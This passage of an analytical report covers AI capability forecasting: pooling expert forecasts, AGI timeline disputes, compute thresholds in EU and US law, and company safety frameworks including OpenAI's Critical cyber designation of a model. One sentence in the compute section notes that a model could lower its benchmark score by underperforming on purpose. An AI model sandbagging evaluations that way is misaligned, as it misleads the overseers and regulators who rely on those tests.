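$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{stated uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

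where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means.

If five forecasters have means of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, the average variance within forecasters is 100. The means differ from their average by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the squares of these differences average 200. The total variance is the sum of the two, 300, so the standard deviation is about 17.

Suppose the five forecasts also share an error with a standard deviation of 15 points, which none of the five has allowed for. This adds 225 to the variance, so the true total is 525 and the true standard deviation is about 23 points. The disagreement does not change, because the shared error moves all five forecasts by the same amount. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, an 80% interval based on the pooled forecast would contain the result only about 67% of the time.

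Agreement among forecasters can make the pooled forecast understate uncertainty even more. If all five forecasters had given a mean of 50, the pooled standard deviation would have fallen to 10, but the correct figure would still be 18.

### The least error a group can make

Although disagreement can't reveal a shared error, it does put a lower limit on how wrong the forecasters will be on average. If the score turns out to be $y$, then

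$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y - \mu_i)^2 = (y - \bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

The last term is the disagreement. In the example, the forecasters' squared errors will average 200 if the score is exactly 50, and more otherwise. But each forecaster expects a squared error of 100, so the group has understated its uncertainty. An organiser can see this before the result is known.

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts. They then fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the distributions. Across all questions of this type in the first three surveys, the experts' stated uncertainty made up 49% of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement among them made up 51%.

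By the formula above, the experts' ranges were wide enough only if their average forecast is almost exactly right every time. That is very unlikely, given how far off the panel's benchmark forecasts have already been. Among members of the public, stated uncertainty made up only 37% of the variance, so their ranges were clearly too narrow. Anything here that goes beyond the published shares is my own inference, and it depends on the distributions the researchers fitted, especially in the tails. Careless answers would also add disagreement.

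The balance between stated uncertainty and disagreement also changes with the length of the forecast. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI, the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the part of the variance due to stated uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Converted back into standard deviations, stated uncertainty grew from 4.6 to 16 points and disagreement from 3.4 to 15. The experts gave wider ranges for the later date, but their central estimates spread apart proportionally faster. For the share of drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement instead fell from 59% of the variance for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

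### When disagreement is a fair guide to uncertainty

Economists have faced the same problem with forecasts of inflation and growth, where the spread between forecasters is easy to measure and the real uncertainty is not. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, divide each forecaster's error into a part that is common to everyone and a part that is particular to that person. The uncertainty is then

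$$U = D + \sigma^2_{\text{common}}$$

where $D$ is the disagreement and $\sigma^2_{\text{common}}$ is how much the forecasters expect future common shocks to vary. $U$ describes the error of a typical forecaster, so it differs from the variance of the pooled forecast.

If disagreement is 200 and the common shocks have a standard deviation of 3, $U$ is 200 + 9 = 209. Its square root is 14.5, close to the 14.1 that disagreement alone would give, so the spread is an excellent guide. If the common shocks have a standard deviation of 15, the square root of $U$ is 20.6 and the spread is a poor guide. Lahiri and Sheng conclude that the reliability of disagreement depends on how stable the forecasting environment is and how far ahead people forecast. They found direct support for this in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters.

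For AI benchmarks, the spread among forecasts is therefore more informative about next month's best score than about the best score in two years. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was a common shock of this kind, and forecasters who agreed closely in June 2024 on where the trend was heading would all have been wrong.

Some informal evidence suggests that forecasters' views on AI move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks when several well-known people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Some of this shared movement is a sensible response to the same news, but it also means that ten such forecasts provide much less evidence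 than ten independent ones would.

Even when disagreement goes with larger errors, it may only show which questions are hard. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested this with 928 forecasts of asset prices made by seven AI "advisors", all built on Google's Gemini models. The average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and by 21.1 in the quarter with the most. The errors of a rule that predicted no change in price rose similarly across the same groups, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. The advisors agreed about assets whose prices moved little, and their agreement did not identify cases where they had any special skill.

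The study comes from the company that runs the advisors, covers four overlapping periods and was not preregistered, but its method is easy to apply to benchmarks. If the best score on a benchmark is already 97%, forecasters will agree and their errors will be small, but someone who predicts no change will also have a small error.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

Forecasters may disagree because they are predicting different things, so it helps to check for this before treating a disagreement as a dispute about AI. The table lists common sources of disagreement and a test for each.

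| Source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One forecaster counts all of a benchmark's problems and another leaves out the hardest | Have both answer the same written question |
| Conditions | One expects a standard harness and another the developer's own | Have each forecast under the other's conditions |
| Information | One knows of a recent result that the other has missed | Share it and let both revise |
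| Trend window | One fits growth since 2019 and another growth since 2024 | Have each calculate a forecast from the other's window |
| Drivers of progress | One expects more compute to be enough and another thinks a new method is needed | Ask which early result would change each one's mind |

In a hypothetical case, one forecaster predicts that a model will score 60% and another predicts 92%. The second assumed the developer's harness, and predicts 68% with the standard harness that the first assumed. The difference in harness therefore accounts for 24 of the 32 points between them, and they disagree by 8 points with the same harness.

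The reasons LEAP's panellists gave for their forecasts show how differences in information arise. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. According to Murphy and colleagues, the most common reason for a high forecast was a January 2025 claim that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. Most of the experts with low forecasts did not mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as company talk. Telling the others about the claim would have quickly shown how much of the gap came from missing information and how much from distrust of the company.

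Experts with high and low forecasts for FrontierMath both reasoned from the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. One expert with a high forecast expected gains to accelerate as scores approached 50%. Experts with low forecasts often said that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat end of the curve. The best score when they answered was 19%. An S-shaped curve that starts at zero is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so 19% could be past the steepest point only if the ceiling was below 38%. The experts therefore disagreed about the ceiling, or about whether the underlying ability would keep growing at the same pace. The best score passed 38% before the end of 2025, which showed that the ceiling was higher than that long before the forecast date of 2030.

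Panellists also disagreed about what drives progress. Some expected AI to speed up its own development, while others thought limited energy supplies or a lack of good training data would slow it down. Rewording the question can't reconcile these views.

The experts' professions explain very little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the tests could have missed modest differences. Even so, a panel with equal numbers from each field might not include the main opposing views.

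### Two AGI dates about twenty years apart

AGI forecasts show how hard it can be to separate these sources. In the spring of 2026, the median date on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), has given dates within a few years of 2030 since late 2020.

The definitions differ in ways that partly cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The AI Futures Project's target is AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. That is a higher standard of skill, but a system could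 meet it inside a company before it was on sale or cheap enough for the institute's definition. (A footnote to the institute's own article describes its target as beating "the top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.)

The 2050 date also has a condition attached. It is the panel's median if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

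$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The same adjustment lowers the panel's conditional chance of 75% by 2065 to 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may not be consistent with each other, but accounting for the condition widens the gap with Kokotajlo.

It is harder to say how many years the definitions account for, because nobody appears to have asked both groups about both targets. But the effect can be large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The paper also reports that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

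Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time needed to deploy AI. This is doubtful, because the survey asked in both cases when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Much of the gap is probably an inconsistency in how people respond to the two wordings, and if so, no amount of care in converting between definitions will remove it. (Language models drafted most of the report, with researchers at the policy institute RAND directing and checking them.)

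Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition of AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 using Metaculus's definition, a much later date than Metaculus's own forecasters gave. The article notes that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI, and that the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out.

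Forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to compare, because they depend little on what AGI means. Even at the slowest doubling time discussed earlier, the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by September 2027, but the LEAP experts' median date was 2030. So the panel also expects slower progress on a measurable target, and differences in definition can't fully explain its late AGI date.

### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

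Misreporting what forecasters were asked can create a disagreement or hide one. In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. The organisers asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The original report by Murphy and colleagues presented these predicted shares of panellists as the probabilities of the scenarios.

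Readers of the report objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, one expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's main choice.

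A forecaster who is 51% confident that progress will be unmistakably rapid might answer 100%, the vote they consider most likely, or 51%, their average expectation. We can't tell from the survey's results which kind of answer people gave. Members of the public gave rapid progress 26%, more than the experts did, even though they expected less progress than the experts on most other questions. Different readings of the question might explain this.

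Critics also thought even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee in some homes. Someone who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. One of the researchers replied that the words "best matching" were meant to cover such cases. The researcher also said that asking people to predict the panel's vote let the researchers reward accurate answers to a question with no objective result.

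That is a reasonable defence of the question, but not of reporting its answers as probabilities. The institute corrected the wording by early December 2025, about three weeks after publication. The corrected report says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The panel's FrontierMath forecast could be misread in a similar way. The statement that 23% of experts expected AI to master the benchmark by 2030 means that 23% of them had a median forecast of at least 90%, not that the panel gave mastery a 23% chance. An expert with a median of 85% would not count towards the 23%, but might still think there was a 40% chance of a score above 90%.

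### Ways of combining forecasts

An organiser who wants one number has to choose how to combine the forecasts, and that choice can affect the result more than any single forecaster's answer. If five people give probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90% that a model will pass a certain score by next year, the median is 10% and the mean is about 33%.

| Method | Result | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|
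| Median | 10% | Two of the five think it more likely than not |
| Average of probabilities | 33% | Nobody holds a view close to 33% |
| Average weighted by record | 56% | How much evidence there is for the weights |

The weighted average gives the two highest forecasts 30% and 40% of the weight and each of the others 10%, on the assumption that the two most optimistic forecasters did best last year.

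One careless or extreme person can't easily distort the median, so it suits a large survey. But the median would still be 10% if the two optimists had said 11% and 12%. The medians for a set of outcomes also may not add up to 100%. If three people divide their probability between three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, which totals only 90%. Murphy and colleagues therefore used averages for such questions.

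Averaging probabilities keeps everyone's view in the result, but it can be too cautious when people have different information. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate, equally strong piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging the probabilities from well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. This may matter less for AI, because forecasters have often been too confident and the average's extra caution partly corrects for that.

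An organiser can also combine numerical forecasts by averaging the forecasters' percentiles instead of their probabilities. For the five forecasters from the start of this section, averaging percentiles gives a distribution centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, which does not reflect their disagreement. Averaging probabilities gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 17. A reader who saw only one of these summaries could not tell how far apart the five forecasters were.

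Weighting forecasters by their track record makes sense if the record is long enough to separate skill from luck. For AI it usually isn't, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Several benchmark results can have the same cause, so a forecaster who was right about reasoning models may have ten good scores that reflect one good guess. Weights based on those scores would favour optimists after a year of fast progress and sceptics after a slow one.

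Whether agreement among forecasters seems useful can depend on how their forecasts are combined. When at least six of Ramdowar's seven AI advisors predicted the same direction for a price, their average forecast got the direction right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But following the majority when fewer agreed was right 54% of the time, so the apparent benefit of agreement disappeared. Publishing the individual forecasts alongside the combined one lets others check how much the result depends on the method.

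### What structured debate has settled

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on evidence that could settle the matter. Debate works best when one side lacks a fact, as the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament before they took into account the jump in the record score on the MATH benchmark.

Forecasters have been harder to bring into agreement when they have different ideas about how the world changes. In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster, by 2100. The median probability was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group, and neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered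 by 2030 and would bring their views closer. One of the best was expected to close the gap by only about 1 percentage point out of 20.

The two groups agreed much more about the very long term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction or a major fall in population within the next thousand years. The project therefore clarified that much of the dispute was about how soon these effects could happen. However, it involved few people, and nobody can score its question for decades. Debates about next year's benchmark scores should be easier to settle.

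To test whether a proposed question would help, suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that a model will pass a benchmark by the end of next year and Ben gives 20%. The proposed question is whether a small model trained with a new method will show a clear gain by March.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clear gain by March | 75% | 20% |
| Forecast if there is a gain | 80% | 60% |
| Forecast if there is no gain | 40% | 10% |
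| Forecast now | 70% | 20% |

Their forecasts are 50 points apart now, but will be 20 apart if there is a gain and 30 if there isn't. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the new method, and they can expect to learn something useful by March. If their conditional forecasts were 50 points apart in both cases, the result of the experiment would be irrelevant to their dispute.

New evidence can also narrow disagreement between groups without a debate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to predict AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The public's average barely changed,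 from 7.18 to 7.25, and its gap with the experts widened. The smaller gap shows that experts and superforecasters reacted similarly to the same period, but both groups' forecasts could still be too high or too low.

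## Where laws and company policies already rely on forecasts

The laws now in force rely mostly on training compute, the one quantity a developer can predict well, so lawmakers can write rules for future models before forecasters agree on what those models will be able to do. Company policies set limits based on what a model can do, but companies usually find out whether a model has reached a limit by testing it, after much of its training is done.

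### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold is about 17 times Chinchilla's training compute and about a quarter of what Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

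Under the EU AI Act, a forecast can trigger a provider's duty to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must do so within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The reason for including forecasts is in Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Developers allocate compute before a training run begins, so they can know that a model will meet the threshold before they finish training it.

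Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model for 90 days, starting on 1 June, on 20,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. The run will use about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and will pass the threshold in mid-June, but the developer knows this on 1 March. On a plain reading of Article 52, the notice is due by 15 March, eleven weeks before training starts.

In that notice, the provider predicts compute but not ability. But the provider can also use the notice to challenge the presumption by arguing that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider has no test results, so it has to forecast what the model will be unable to do. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months and with new evidence, and by then it can usually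 test the finished model.

### Estimated dates in the Code of Practice

Providers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life, from development onwards. Signatories divide each kind of risk into tiers by what a model could do or help someone do. They also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories have to explain their assumptions.

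This is the clearest duty to forecast capability in these rules. METR's (2025) template for companies writing their own frameworks includes a separate section for it, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the Code, defines three tiers each for cyber attacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but it gives no estimated dates. OpenAI may well have made an estimate that appears only in the full document, but outsiders can't check its accuracy.

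OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework on 28 May. On 1 September, it decided that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks in its older policy, the Preparedness Framework. That policy defines Critical in almost the same words that the new framework uses for Tier 3. If OpenAI had published an estimated date for Tier 3 in May, anyone could have checked it within 14 weeks.

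### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers developers who have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or who have begun training one and intend to use that much. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Coverage can therefore depend on planned compute, as in the EU. California's threshold is ten times higher, and Meta's Llama 3 model falls below it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

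Those larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and test for dangerous capabilities. The law addresses "catastrophic" risks, which OpenAI's framework summarises as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. "Foreseeable" implies some thought about the future, but a developer can comply without predicting a score or a date. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both the Californian law and the Code, and its only numbers about the future are deadlines for reviews and updates.

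New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and uses compute and revenue in the same way. In Illinois's SB 315 and other state bills, the relevant points are whether coverage depends on compute that a developer only intends to use, and whether any clause requires a developer to estimate what its future models will be able to do.

### Is compute a good stand-in?

The main argument for basing thresholds on training compute is that a developer knows the figure early and can't easily dispute it. Outsiders can check it roughly, which is enough unless the model is close to the threshold. A benchmark score is much easier to dispute, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A model could also lower its score by doing badly on purpose, which wouldn't change its compute figure. A compute threshold also spares small companies the expense of proving that their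 models are harmless.

The argument against this presumption is that post-training and better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a developer could match the abilities of a $10^{25}$ FLOP model two years later with between $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the presumption would not apply to the newer model.

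Lowering the threshold each year would catch such models, but also a growing number of less capable ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the EU's threshold covered every frontier model at the time but might change. The Commission has the power to update it.

How much a compute threshold's mistakes matter depends on what happens to the models it flags. If the next step is a careful test, flagging a harmless model costs its developer some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may be required to test it. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

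### How companies anticipate their own limits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. Critical models need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI has to recognise them during training. A reliable forecast would be most valuable here, but in practice companies rely on repeated tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found that developers typically planned to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled.

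Testing at intervals still involves a forecast, because a model can cross a limit between two tests. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with this by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response before the model reaches the critical level.

How far below depends on how fast the ability is growing. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and the critical level is a certain length of cyber task. If that length doubles every 8 months, as the UK AI Security Institute first estimated, it grows by a factor of 1.30 between tests, so the alert should be no higher than 77% of the critical level. With the institute's revised figure of 4.7 months, the factor is 1.56 and the alert should be no higher than 64%. A company that set its alert at 77% on the strength of the first estimate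 could find that a model had passed both lines between one test and the next. (Noise in the tests calls for a wider margin still.)

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff informally forecast whether further training would raise a model's results before the next full round of tests. Version 3, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular Risk Reports and a published Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets out when the company intends to have better safeguards, but readers also need to know when a model is likely to require them.

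Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The company also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better tools and prompts.

### Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra gave the Preparedness Framework its hardest test so far. These are the main steps.

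| Date | OpenAI's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Upcoming models may reach High in cyber | Rising scores on hacking challenges |
| February 2026 | Treats a model as High for the first time | Assessment of a finished model |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | A few days of internal tests, and expert opinion |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | More tests, including expert-led attacks |

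OpenAI's late-2025 warning that upcoming models might reach High was a real forecast. According to the aggregator Particle News, scores on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A few months after the warning, OpenAI deployed a model that it treated as High. This counts in the method's favour, although OpenAI gave no probability and its models were already close to that level.

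OpenAI's August statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported an unfinished measurement of Astra, a model that already existed, rather than a forecast. The company wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after tests "over the past few days". It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and evaluation.

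OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much more a model could do, and OpenAI was worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser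 to run commands on the computer running it, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Whether it satisfies the definition is less clear, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and the published expert tests describe one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It also had a good reason not to wait for more, since the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If $p$ is the probability that a model is Critical, $H$ is the harm from missing this and $D$ is the cost of unnecessary safeguards, it pays to act when

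$$p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If the harm would be 50 times the cost, the company should act at any probability above 2%.

Safeguards have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

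Neither of OpenAI's two posts mentions a prediction of Astra's cyber level from before its training. "Cannot rule out" is too vague to score as a forecast, because it would have been true at a probability of 5% or 60%. Tests triggered safeguards before release, as OpenAI designed the framework to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September with the Critical designation at the top. But the first doubt arose less than four weeks before the release, too late to affect the decision to train the model.

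### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed moving the decision earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in other industries.

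OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the review process. A colleague from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

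A safety case for training, unlike one for a finished product, has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The model at the end of the run will be more capable than the one the developer can test at the start. The developer can forecast how capable the final model will be, build containment strong enough for a wide range of outcomes, or stop to test along the way. Forecasts of reinforcement-learning runs have so far been checked only over a factor of two or three in compute. A developer planning a tenfold increase could test the model and renew the case after each doubling, which would mean three stops before the end.

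By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews test models and safeguards as they are at each stage, so they still depend more on measurement than prediction.

### Proposed limits since October 2026

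On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, which he also calls log-perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. A developer could forecast this loss before training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the losses he published for OpenAI's main evaluation text. The middle column converts each loss, taken to be in nats, into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

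| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" in the last range, but he doesn't know what they will be, and he says it was not obvious in advance that the earlier ones would appear where they did. He proposes a limit on loss, which would not require developers to guess which ability comes next. A scaling law can roughly predict the loss a planned run will reach, so the limit could apply before the run begins. Developers would agree not to cross it until they had met a stated safety goal, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

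Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better basis than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

A limit on loss also has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Such a limit would miss those gains, as a limit on pretraining compute does.

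Companies also can't compare their losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose one developer's model has a loss of 0.80 per token on tokens that average four characters, and another's has a loss of 0.70 per token on tokens that average three. The first model is the better predictor, because its loss per character is 0.200 and the second's is 0.233. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this problem, but a company that had trained its model on more text of the same kind would still have an advantage.

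OpenAI repeated its call for shared standards on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published his own proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments before companies train or deploy powerful models. An assessment before training would have to include some forecast of capability, because there would be no model to test.

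His other main proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. This requires no forecast, because a regulator could enforce the wait by checking dates, whatever the model could do. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

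## What a forecast needs before a regulator can act on it

A regulator who must decide about a model before its training can't wait for certainty. What matters is how likely a harmful outcome has to be before a precaution is worth its cost. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain with examples such as evacuating a city before a possible hurricane. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$. If the harmful event has probability $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so it pays to act when

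$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If better security for a training run costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the regulator should require it whenever the probability of that loss is above 5%. The rule given earlier for Astra, $D/(D+H)$, gives the same threshold if the safeguards cost $D$ whether or not they turn out to be needed and $H$ is the loss minus that cost. Both calculations assume that the precaution always works. If it prevented the loss only half the time, the threshold would rise to 10%.

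If a regulator would act on a chance of danger as low as 5%, the median forecast is little help in deciding what to do. Suppose a model is dangerous if it scores above 80% on some test, and three forecasters give bell-shaped distributions for its score.

| Median | Standard deviation | Chance of a score above 80% | Precaution worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 points | 0.6% | No |
| 60% | 15 points | 9% | Yes |
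| 68% | 6 points | 2.3% | No |

The first two forecasters agree on the median but would advise opposite actions. The third expects the highest score and would still advise against the precaution.

The forecasts of Olympiad gold from the 2022 tournament show how much this can matter. A gold medal harms nobody, but suppose for illustration that the same costs applied. The superforecasters' 2.3% implies an expected loss of $23 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so they would have advised doing nothing. The experts' 8.6% implies a loss of $86 million, so they would have advised paying for the precaution. Even the method of pooling the forecasts could change the advice, since the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 5.5% and their geometric mean is 4.4%. A regulator only has to resolve a disagreement when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold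 had been 1% or 20%, both groups would have given the same advice.

A forecast that can carry a decision like this has to meet eight requirements.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A target tied to a harm | Trials with people show that models with higher scores give more harmful help |
| Registration before the run | An outside body holds a dated copy from before training began |
| A full distribution | The regulator can read off the chance of exceeding any score |
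| Comparison with a simple trend | The method has beaten a trend line on past cases |
| Published scoring | Misses appear beside successes, under a rule chosen in advance |
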